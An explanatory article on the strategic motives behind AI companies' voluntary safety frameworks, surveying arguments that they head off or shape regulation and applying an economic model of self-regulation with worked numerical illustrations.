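# Strategic reasons for publishing voluntary safety frameworks: heading off regulation, framing the debate and easing pressure for binding rules

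## What safety frameworks are and why a firm might publish one

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests advanced AI models for severe risks and what it will do if they reach stated danger levels. The AI developer Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework. These were voluntary public commitments, a form of self-regulation in which firms set rules for themselves, alone or as an industry.

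Companies and their critics disagree about what safety frameworks are for. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post announcing a rewrite of its policy, Anthropic says it had wanted the policy to force it to build safeguards and had hoped rivals and governments would follow. Critics say a framework can also serve a political purpose by making a law look unnecessary, supplying the terms in which lawmakers later write one, or calming a public that might otherwise demand stricter rules.

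### What a framework contains

Safety frameworks usually address catastrophic risk. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, and acknowledge that it is somewhat arbitrary. There is no common standard for how much of this risk is acceptable, so each company decides for itself.

A company starts by naming risk categories, most commonly help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each category it sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before the company must add safeguards. Staff or outside experts then run evaluations to test whether a model has come near the threshold. The tests have to draw out everything the model can do, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. If the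 model crosses the threshold, the company must protect the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft and limit how the model is used, for example by filtering out dangerous requests. Many frameworks also set conditions for pausing if the safeguards are not ready or not sufficient.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025, for example, required stricter safeguards if a model could significantly help a person with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company activated those safeguards for some models that month. Deciding whether a model meets that condition has proved difficult. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests. The company said it could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the tests could not establish that the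 risk was high.

The wording of the commitments also varies in strength. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a clause in which Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, but the clause doesn't define those safeguards. Meta's clause was firmer. The company said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. It looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025.

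| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that call for new protections | 9 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | When and how often to test | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and dangerous use | 12 |
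| Halting deployment | When to hold back a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When to stop building a model | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Revision | How and when to update the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies planned for revisions to their frameworks, but four made no promise to halt development. The count of companies that did promise to halt is now out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel grades AI companies, found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

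Revision rules matter because companies use them often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions from several companies and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the texts independently, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

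### How many companies have one

Twelve companies have published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Companies promised to publish one at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Alaga and colleagues found only four that September. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number more than doubled in 2025. Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026.

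METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that made the Seoul promise but had not published a framework by December 2025, including prominent developers such as Mistral of France and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) of China. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish a full framework.

The largest American developers are now legally required to publish a safety framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires one from developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Anthropic responded by keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy,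 which it still describes as voluntary, separate from a compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal duties. Questions about why firms publish therefore apply most directly to frameworks written before the law and to later commitments that go beyond it.

### Eight possible motives

- Reducing risk: managers who fear what a future model could do may want a written rule in place before a launch date and a competitor's release put them under pressure.
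- Preparing for expected law: a company that foresees a legal duty can hire testers and write procedures early. The Future of Life Institute observed five companies publishing or updating fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.
- Winning customers, staff and investors: Alaga and colleagues note that many AI companies want to look responsible. A bank choosing a supplier, or a researcher choosing an employer, may prefer a company with a framework.
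- Limiting liability: after an accident, a company can offer its written procedures as evidence that it took care. The text can also help the other side if staff ignored it, and under SB 53 a materially false statement about compliance can cost up to $1 million.
- Heading off regulation: a company may act voluntarily so that a law does not pass, or passes later or in a weaker form.
- Framing: a company may try to influence which risks, remedies and words lawmakers treat as the natural ones. Lawmakers who start from the companies' own documents may think first of published thresholds and only later, if at all, of licences.
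- Easing public pressure: voters who hear that companies already test for weapons risks may ask less of their representatives. At its worst this becomes safety washing, which means presenting a company as safer than its conduct warrants. Alaga and colleagues point out that most people lack the expertise to check such claims.
- Raising rivals' costs: a company may favour rules that burden competitors more than itself. One that already has a framework has paid for much of what a law modelled on frameworks would demand.

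A single act can serve several of these motives at once. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, it also argued that the bill would stop rivals from dropping safety commitments to gain an edge. A company that sincerely wants safeguards has good reason to argue this, since safeguards cost money and a rival without them can undercut it. But a company that wants to burden its rivals could make the same argument, so the endorsement alone doesn't show which motive weighed more.

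Other motives conflict, since a company cannot want a bill to fail and also want it to burden rivals. But it can want a mild law in place of a strict one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by a Washington think tank, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. That result would equally please a company that feared strict rules and one that had hoped from the start to see its own practice become a legal minimum.

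People within a company may also support a framework for different reasons. A safety researcher may draft one to stop a dangerous launch, a lawyer may soften its wording, and a lobbyist may show it to a legislator as proof that no bill is needed. Anthropic's own account suggests such differences. The company hoped its policy would compel it to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and such a rule is useful only if some people in the company might otherwise launch without them. The people who apply a framework may also have different reasons for supporting it than the people who can set it aside. At OpenAI, for example, leadership can override the internal Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants the company to give up.

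Research on organisations offers two explanations of how a company can mislead without anyone planning to. Zhu takes one from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which is that nobody in a specialised organisation sees the sum of its small departures from the rules. If so, a company's summary of its changes would have gaps, but they would not favour the company. The other explanation is that organisations let the formal structure they display diverge from what they do, in which case unfavourable changes should be harder to see. Zhu's figures fit the second explanation better. In their own accounts, the companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, against 52% of those that strengthened one.

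### Motive, political effect and safety effect

Why a company published a framework, how the framework affected regulation and whether it reduces risk are separate questions. People often confuse them, for example by inferring from a delayed law that the company meant to delay it.

A company's motive for publishing a framework does not determine the framework's effects. If a company sincerely writes a careful policy and keeps to it, a legislator who trusts the company may decide that a bill can wait, although nobody at the company wanted that. A company that publishes a framework only to impress legislators can still improve safety if it hires testers and builds filters that block dangerous requests so that it has something to show them. Anthropic reports that it developed better filters in order to comply with its own policy, and if those filters work, they improve safety whatever its motives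 were.

Each question needs different evidence. Establishing motive means finding out what people in the company knew, wanted and were willing to fund at the time. Anthropic's published list of its original hopes helps somewhat, but the company wrote it two and a half years after the policy, with its reputation at stake.

Judging the political effect of safety frameworks means comparing what lawmakers did with what they would have done if no framework had existed. Frameworks can make binding rules more likely or less likely. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of AI rules and cases, reproduces part of SB 53, in which California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. It also found that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. California then codified the voluntary practice,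 making it a legal duty. An opponent of the bill could have cited the same practice to argue that no law was needed.

A framework's effect on safety depends on whether it would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and on whether the company will follow it. Alaga and colleagues assess the two separately in their rubric. Most published assessments mainly cover what the companies promise. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave no company more than a B- for its framework. Low marks are a reason to doubt that the frameworks protect much, but readers cannot tell from them why the companies wrote the frameworks, and a company with a weak framework may still have good engineers.

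### Two meanings of "preemption"

Economists who study self-regulation use "preemption" for what the list above calls heading off regulation, when firms act first and the legislature then does less or nothing. American lawyers use "federal preemption" to mean something different, a national law overriding state laws on the same matter. Under a milder version, floor preemption, the national law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive.

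Federal preemption of state AI laws is disputed in the United States. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override existing and future state laws. AI companies have taken different sides. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), Anthropic opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws in 2025, while OpenAI urged California to harmonise with federal and global frameworks instead of adding its own requirements.

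A company might back a mild federal law because it would override stricter state laws, in which case federal preemption would be a way of heading off regulation. To avoid confusion, "preemption" from here on refers only to national law overriding state law, and the economists' idea is called "heading off regulation".

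## The argument that AI safety frameworks serve to avoid regulation, and the replies

The argument that companies publish safety frameworks to head off regulation does not need to assume that anyone is lying. In its strongest form, it identifies a reason to publish that would apply even to a company with no interest in safety:

1. Binding rules would cost the company more than a framework does.
2. Lawmakers and voters who see a company restrain itself become less keen to regulate it, or more willing to accept rules close to its own practice.
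3. The company knows this.
4. The company therefore has a reason to publish a framework, even if it cares nothing for safety.

The claims about cost, lawmakers and what companies know are all empirical. The claim about cost would be false if the law a company expected required little more than its framework, or hurt competitors enough to leave the company better off. The claim about lawmakers would be false if legislatures regulated just as soon and as strictly as they would have without the frameworks. Internal records could refute the claim about what companies know, for example by showing that executives expected a framework to attract regulation.

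The argument shows only that a company has a reason to publish a safety framework to avoid regulation, and companies don't act on every reason they have. Even a company that sincerely fears its own models would gain from avoiding an expensive law. Critics who say that avoiding regulation was the actual motive have to show that it influenced the people who decided to publish the framework. If they also object to the result, they have to show that the public would have been better off with the law.

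### Would a law cost more than a framework?

When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude or make its products less available. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, quote this assurance as a sign that frameworks may do little to change what companies already do. The assurance covered only the products of the time, though, and a framework burdens a company mainly when a new model crosses a threshold. Even then, the company can rewrite its own framework, whereas it would have to persuade a legislature to change a law with the same text.

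Interviews with policy experts mostly support the claim that companies would rather avoid strict rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought legal barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars.

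A former congressional staffer pointed to an exception, a law that copies a large company's existing practices and so mainly burdens its competitors. Whether a law would burden the company more than its framework therefore depends on which law it expects.

Opponents of AI regulation often accuse large developers of wanting strict rules. They usually mean the kind of regulatory capture that the economist George Stigler described in 1971, in which established firms seek requirements such as licences to keep newcomers out. On this view, a bill that the leading companies support probably serves them, and legislators should be wary of it. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some warnings about capture, because the companies making them seem to benefit from doing so. One of their examples is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates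 who shared its views on technology. Some writers call it "reverse regulatory capture" when an industry warns about capture in order to stay unregulated. Wei and colleagues also cite a study which found that talk of capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry.

People can also raise the concern in good faith. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose it to capture, because they lack expertise and rely on the dominant technology companies for it. But they will depend on those companies just as much when judging whether a voluntary framework is good enough as when writing laws. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society with funding from outside the industry.

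### How frameworks could influence lawmakers

Yew and Judge give the most detailed account of how safety measures might weaken regulation. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how the makers of file-sharing programs designed their software to reduce the burden of copyright law. Wu distinguished between avoiding a law, by acting so that it doesn't apply or is hard to enforce, and changing it, mainly through lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that companies can use technology to do both.

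They give three examples of avoidance, all of which concern data:

- Encryption: privacy laws generally apply to data that identify a person, so a company can argue that they don't cover encrypted data. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used an encryption technique to check whether online advertisements had led to purchases in shops, without handing each other their full records.
- Decentralised training: with federated learning, users' own devices do part of the training and send back only the resulting updates. The company can then say that it never collected the data. Google told the European Union in 2021 that such techniques would prevent some systems from meeting the dataset requirements in the draft AI Act.
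- Synthetic data: when a model generates the training data, a developer can argue that there is nobody whose consent it needs and no author to credit. The model that generated the data may still have learned from real people's work.

Their other three examples concern changes to the law. Companies ask for exemptions for open-source releases, arguing that these are a source of innovation. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final Act exempts it in many cases. Because "open source" has no settled definition, a company may also benefit from calling a model open source when others dispute the label, as Meta did with its Llama models.

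Alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as its developer intends, may change the law less directly. Some use one AI model to evaluate another's answers. Yew and Judge argue that talk of automatic safety draws lawmakers' attention away from the workers who label data and test models. Such talk can also make it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong.

The example closest to safety frameworks is model evaluation. Frameworks rest on what Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, called "if-then commitments" in 2024, under which a company adds safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. According to Yew and Judge, companies describe their tests as rigorous, which makes the commitments look dependable, but also call the science of testing "nascent", which gives them a reason to ask governments for research funding and patience. OpenAI used the word in a 2023 submission to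 the US government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used it in 2024 when discussing SB 1047, a California bill stricter than the later SB 53, and called the early state of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Companies then help to pay for the research. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, all contributed to an AI Safety Fund that gives grants for work on evaluations. The research lends credibility to the tests, and so to the frameworks. Yew and Judge compare the process to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a wildfire has nothing left to burn.

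A company can consistently call a test rigorous enough to act on and too unsettled to write into a statute, because it can replace a bad test in its framework much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But a company that argues this way should be able to say what results would make the science mature enough, since otherwise the argument justifies waiting indefinitely. Yew and Judge show that companies have made the argument, but not that it changed any legislator's vote. They also don't claim that the techniques fail to protect people. Their clearest example of a legal result is the open-source exemption, which companies won without relying on safety frameworks.

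Wei and colleagues asked their experts which channels of influence mattered most in American AI policy. The experts most often named these six:

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Promote certain problems, standards or regulatory approaches | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials in meetings and at events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers and research centres | 10 |
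| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Use their technical and social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Pay for content and host events with news outlets | 7 |

In their discussion of agenda-setting, Wei and colleagues report that a think tank executive told them announcements such as Anthropic's policy in effect set the agenda for regulation. That claim is about framing the debate, not preventing a law. Wei and colleagues add that such influence isn't always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

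The counts record informed opinion from early 2024, when few frameworks existed. The interviewer showed each expert a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, so the answers partly reflect the list. Most experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. The experts named 14 different goals for regulation, which suggests that they would often disagree about whether a policy was against the public interest.

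In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports. They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fitted a pattern. One of the two most common groups consisted of narratives in which regulation is unnecessary, excessive or obsolete, such as the claim that it stifles innovation. The other consisted of violations and contentious readings of existing law, including antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

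The study identifies the kinds of influence journalists reported, but it can't establish how common each kind is, because reporters choose what to cover and private meetings seldom reach the news. Companies also had unusual reason to lobby around the four events, and several articles may describe the same conduct. A case can fit a pattern without evidence that policy changed as a result, so it is weaker evidence than capture in Wei and colleagues' sense. A company can call a bill red tape without having published a safety framework, so the count provides little evidence about the effect of frameworks. Governments can also have their own reasons for regulating less. Birhane and colleagues note that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, openly called for deregulation in October 2025.

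American agencies invite written comments on proposed rules, and critics have suggested that companies use these comments to overwhelm regulators with technical information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

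Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone give companies control of the information regulators see. This finding does not cover lobbying or private meetings. A regulator may also trust a well-known developer's unsourced claim more than another group's sourced one, and counting citations would not show this.

All four studies describe how companies try to influence policy. To find out whether a voluntary promise lowers the demand for a law, researchers need to compare people who have heard about the promise with people who haven't, as the survey experiments discussed below do.

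### Frameworks as a testing ground for law

Voluntary frameworks may also make regulation more likely. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), Wildeford argues that it is hard to write good rules for a technology when its harms and safeguards are poorly understood. An overly strict rule can block useful products, and a review process can grow until it defeats its own purpose. His example is American environmental reviews, which have held up clean energy projects for years. If companies try a practice voluntarily first, lawmakers can see whether it works before they require it.

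In Wildeford's account, the process begins with one company's policy, such as Anthropic's. Governments and companies then agree on broader promises, as they did at the Seoul summit. Practices that prove workable become industry standards. If some companies ignore them, or the practices prove insufficient, legislators can make them compulsory and add requirements. Wildeford cites aviation as a precedent, where airlines adopted safety standards through their industry associations and federal regulators later built on them. If-then commitments are well suited to becoming law because a legislature can keep the conditional form and substitute its own threshold or safeguard.

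Courts can give a voluntary practice legal force even sooner. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and often looks at what similar companies do. Once most developers test their models for weapons risks, a developer that skips the tests will find it harder to defend itself. Publishing a framework to avoid legal duties could therefore help create a legal duty.

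Wildeford also gives reasons not to rely on voluntary commitments. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed the promise in 2025. A company that keeps an expensive commitment can fall behind competitors that don't. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, whereas AI models can go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. Most industries also learn from their failures, as when the collapse of a Pennsylvania dam in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. But an AI catastrophe might be too large to allow a second attempt. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good beginning and will probably have to become binding.

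A period of voluntary testing can both help lawmakers and delay a law. While companies try out their frameworks, legislators have a reason to wait, and each year of delay benefits companies that want to avoid regulation. When legislators do act, the companies' framing may still narrow the options they consider. California's SB 53 is consistent with both the view that voluntary frameworks help lawmakers and the view that they help companies avoid regulation, because nobody can know what law the state would have passed if companies had published nothing.

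The reply that voluntary frameworks are experiments is strongest where lawmakers set a date for reviewing the results. Without that date, a company can call its framework an experiment for as long as it likes.

### Does profit decide what companies advocate?

Some critics argue that financial pressure leaves companies little choice but to use safety frameworks to head off regulation. Training the most advanced models takes computing power that only large technology companies and major investors can pay for, and they expect a return. If a developer let safety cut deeply into its profits, its backers could move their money and computing power to a competitor, and its researchers might follow. The developers that stay in the lead will then be those that put profit first, whatever their founders wanted, and they will oppose outside constraints or try to shape the ones they can't prevent.

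The argument can hold even if employees are sincere. People who write policy proposals for a developer may learn to avoid ideas that management would reject, and a company has little reason to keep paying for proposals that hurt its business. Critics often cite OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days, after Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered to hire him and his staff. These critics would also predict the weakening of pledges to pause, which the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026.

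But companies under similar financial pressure have taken different positions. Anthropic and OpenAI both need enormous investment, yet they differed over state AI laws in 2025. A critic can reply that each position suited the company's own market. That may be true, but if every position counts as profit-seeking, no evidence could refute the argument. Critics would need to say in advance which policies a profit-driven company would never support. A costly pledge that a company kept while its competitors dropped theirs would also be evidence against the argument.

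The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about companies' motives. A policy analyst thought some companies could be fully committed to protecting public health and safety. A think tank leader said companies selectively share examples of responsible practice, partly to show that regulators have less need to step in. Wei and colleagues also cite news reports that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This is some evidence that companies understand the political value of appearing responsible, but it doesn't show how much that value mattered in a particular company's decision to publish its framework.

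### Would a regulator do better?

Avoiding a law harms the public only if the law would have worked better than what replaced it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central government regulator would do well. He expects regulators to defer to companies that know more than they do. He also worries that a single powerful regulator would give doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who all stand to lose business to AI, one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. Agencies are also slow to adopt new technology, and Congress may not fund them properly. Ball's example is the bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips, which lacks money and uses outdated computer systems despite bipartisan support.

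He proposes that the government license several private bodies to oversee AI developers. Joining one would be voluntary, and each body would check that its members met a heightened standard of care. In return, a member developer would receive protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost, methods and technical standards. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of similar "regulatory markets", also suggests that many private regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than one public regulator, though its model does not include capture.

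Competition could also work against the public, because developers who can choose their inspectors may choose the most lenient. Yew and Judge similarly compare outside evaluators to the credit rating agencies that were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it.

Under his proposal, the government would have to pass a statute to license the private bodies and limit the lawsuits, so the proposal doesn't support leaving safety frameworks entirely voluntary. But it complicates the claim that binding rules cost a company more than a framework, because protection from lawsuits could be worth more to a developer than the inspections cost. Such a developer would have good reason to lobby for this law while opposing a stricter one.

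## An economic model of self-regulation that heads off a law

A voluntary promise can leave the public better off than a law would, because people have to spend time and money to get a law passed. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modeled how firms can take advantage of that cost. If a firm offers the public what a law would bring, minus the cost of campaigning for it, the public has no reason to campaign. Their main example was pollution, and they found conditions under which firms and the public both gain. But they assumed that people can see what firms do and that firms can't undo it. With AI safety frameworks, people often can't see what firms do, and firms can often undo it.

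### How the model works

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) set out the details in a working paper with the same title. The model has three stages:

1. Several identical firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The cut is binding, for example because the firms build it into their equipment.
2. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to organise politically. Organising has a fixed cost, since people have to learn how the pollution affects them, find out which remedies would work and agree on a strategy. If they organise, they lobby for further cuts and the firms lobby against them. The balance of pressure determines what the government requires.
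3. The firms produce and sell their goods. The more pollution they have cut, the higher their costs.

In the first stage, the firms look ahead to what consumers will do in the second. They look for the smallest voluntary cut that makes consumers indifferent between staying at home and organising:

U(V) = U(V + M) − m − f

Here U is the value to a consumer of a total cut, V is the voluntary cut and M is the further cut that a campaign would win. The consumer would spend m on lobbying and f on its share of the cost of organising. The firms make the voluntary cut if it leaves them with higher profits than doing nothing, facing the campaign and paying for their own lobbying.

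The outcome depends on how much it costs consumers to organise politically. If the cost is very high, consumers stay out of politics whatever the firms do, so the firms don't self-regulate. At lower costs, the firms self-regulate just enough to keep consumers out of politics, and they have to do more as organising gets cheaper. If organising becomes cheap enough, keeping consumers out may cost the firms too much, and they then do nothing voluntarily and fight the law instead.

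Voluntary cuts also affect any lobbying that follows. Once firms have made some cuts, further cuts are worth less to consumers and cost firms more, so consumers have less reason to lobby for a law and firms have more reason to lobby against it.

### A worked illustration

A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the logic. Suppose there is one firm, and the only lobbying cost is the cost of organising. Restraint of x is worth 10x to the public and costs the firm x². Organising would cost the public 30 and would certainly win a mandate for restraint of 8.

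The mandate would be worth 80 to the public, but organising to win it would cost 30, leaving a net gain of 50. The firm can match this by offering restraint of 5, which is also worth 50. If people don't organise when they have nothing to gain from it, the firm pays 25 instead of the 64 that the mandate would have cost it. If organising costs 50, the public would gain only 30 from a campaign, so an offer of 3 is enough.

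| Public's cost of organising | Restraint the firm must offer | Value to the public | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 80 | 64 |
| 30 | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 50 | 3 | 30 | 9 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The public gets less as organising becomes more expensive, even though the harm and the mandate it could win stay the same. Whatever organising costs, the public ends up only as well off as if it had campaigned, and the firm keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding a law.

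### When both sides gain

In the full model, consumers do better than they would have done by campaigning against firms that had cut nothing. If consumers campaign after a voluntary cut, the government requires a smaller further cut than it otherwise would, but the difference is less than the voluntary cut, so total pollution falls further. Consumers also spend less on lobbying, so they are better off than if they had campaigned without a voluntary cut. Since the firms choose a cut that makes not campaigning as good for consumers as campaigning after the cut, not campaigning must be better for them than campaigning when there has been no cut. The firms gain too, because otherwise they would not have made the cut.

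The illustration leaves this gain out because its mandate is 8 whatever the firm offers.

Maxwell and colleagues prove the result assuming that lobbying by one side has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. They see no theoretical reason to expect the effect to go in either direction, so its size is an empirical question. If a voluntary cut weakened consumers' threat to campaign, firms could head off a law and leave consumers worse off. In AI, framing could weaken that threat, because a public campaign may achieve less once lawmakers have adopted the companies' terms.

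The result also compares self-regulation with the law that consumers would actually have won, which might be a poor one. In the model, lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society. Each consumer contributes too little to the campaign because they benefit from it even if they don't contribute. This problem is worse for a large group of consumers than for a small group of firms. Voluntary cuts can be even further from the best level and still leave both sides better off, because neither has paid for a campaign.

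Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should let firms agree on pollution limits, because firms that coordinate can head off a law in more cases. They also conclude that governments should be careful about subsidising consumer groups. A subsidy can create a credible threat of regulation where there was none, but if it makes organising too cheap, firms may give up on voluntary pollution cuts, and both sides then pay for a political fight.

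### Claims that the public can't check

Suppose the firm in the illustration claims to deliver 5 but delivers only 2, and nobody outside the firm can tell. People don't campaign because they expect to get 50, but they get 20. The firm pays 4 instead of 25. A campaign would have brought the public 50, so the false claim leaves them 30 worse off. The firm could save even more by delivering nothing.

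The result that both sides gain then no longer holds, because it depends on people comparing a campaign with what the firm really does. Honest firms also suffer. If people learn to treat all such claims as worthless, they will organise even against a firm that would have delivered 5, and that firm will pay 64. An honest firm should therefore be willing to spend up to 39 on proving its claim. De Bettignies, Liu and Robinson (2020), in *Nothing but the Truth?*, study the same temptation in corporate social responsibility, where firms may have reason to exaggerate claims nobody can verify.

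Outsiders can easily check whether an AI company has published a safety framework or a test report. It is much harder for them to check whether the tests revealed everything a model can do, or whether a skilled thief could steal its weights. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI models while they are in use, rates industry self-regulation as the weakest of four scenarios. Three of the methods it considers cannot work under self-regulation because they need a trusted outside body to verify what a company says. The rating applies only to self-regulation without independent certification, so a company that accepted a credible outside verifier could avoid this weakness.

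Maxwell and colleagues note that a voluntary cut has no strategic effect unless it binds the firm. Safety frameworks are not binding in this sense, because companies can rewrite them. If the firm in the illustration openly reduced its restraint from 5 to 2, people would have reason to organise after all, because a campaign would still bring them 50. But they would have to notice the change, and Zhu found that companies often don't clearly identify such changes.

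### The test on toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues tested one of the model's predictions, that firms restrain themselves more when the threat of regulation is greater. They used data on releases of 17 toxic chemicals that were then unregulated in the United States. A 1986 law required factories to report such releases, and the government first published the figures in 1989. Between 1987 and 1992, total releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 40%.

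The threat of regulation is hard to measure directly, so Maxwell and colleagues used membership per thousand residents in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. People in states with many members value the environment more and can organise more easily. The researchers tested whether membership predicted the quantity of chemicals released per dollar of goods shipped by the seven industries that produced most of the pollution. The data covered American states for each year from 1987 to 1992, and the analysis controlled for income, population, land and water area, the value of shipments and the general trend over time.

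Pollution might also affect membership, for example if environmentalists prefer to live in cleaner states. To deal with this, the study used two-stage least squares. It first predicted each state's membership from other characteristics, including education and the Republican share of the 1988 presidential vote, and then estimated how releases varied with predicted membership.

The average state had 2.2 members per thousand residents. Each additional member per thousand was associated with a release rate 0.018 lower, or about 5% of the average rate of 0.357. This estimate was narrowly significant at the 5% level (t = −2.06). In a separate regression, releases also fell further in states with more members.

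These results fit the model but are only moderate evidence for it. The method works only if education and voting affect releases through conservation membership alone, but better-educated states may also have cleaner factories or stricter inspectors. Conservation groups can also pressure firms without threatening them with a law. Maxwell and colleagues cite a study in which firms' share values fell on the day the government published the first figures, which gave managers another reason to cut pollution.

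Release rates also became more similar across states, except in Montana, where they did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that organising remained too difficult there, and point to the Anaconda Copper company's long domination of the state. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the data, and it concerns a single state.

The study did not test whether the cuts prevented any law or left the public better off. It also examined restraint that firms had to report by law. When AI companies published the first safety frameworks, no similar law required them to report whether they were complying.

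### Restraint when a law is uncertain

The illustration assumed that a campaign would certainly succeed, an assumption that Lyon and Maxwell (2004) drop in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*. In their model, the restraint needed to keep an advocacy group out of politics is V = M − k/ρ, where M is the mandate, k is the group's cost of campaigning and ρ is the probability that the law passes. With the numbers used above, reducing the campaign's chance of success from 100% to 50% lowers the restraint the firm needs to offer from 5 to 2.

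It might seem to follow that a more likely law always produces more restraint. Lyon and Maxwell show that it doesn't. Suppose in the illustration that organising costs only 5:

| Chance that the law passes | Offer needed | Cost of the offer | Expected cost of doing nothing | Firm's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.75 | 3 | 5 | Make the offer |
| 50% | 7 | 49 | 32 | Do nothing |
| 100% | 7.5 | 56 | 64 | Make the offer |

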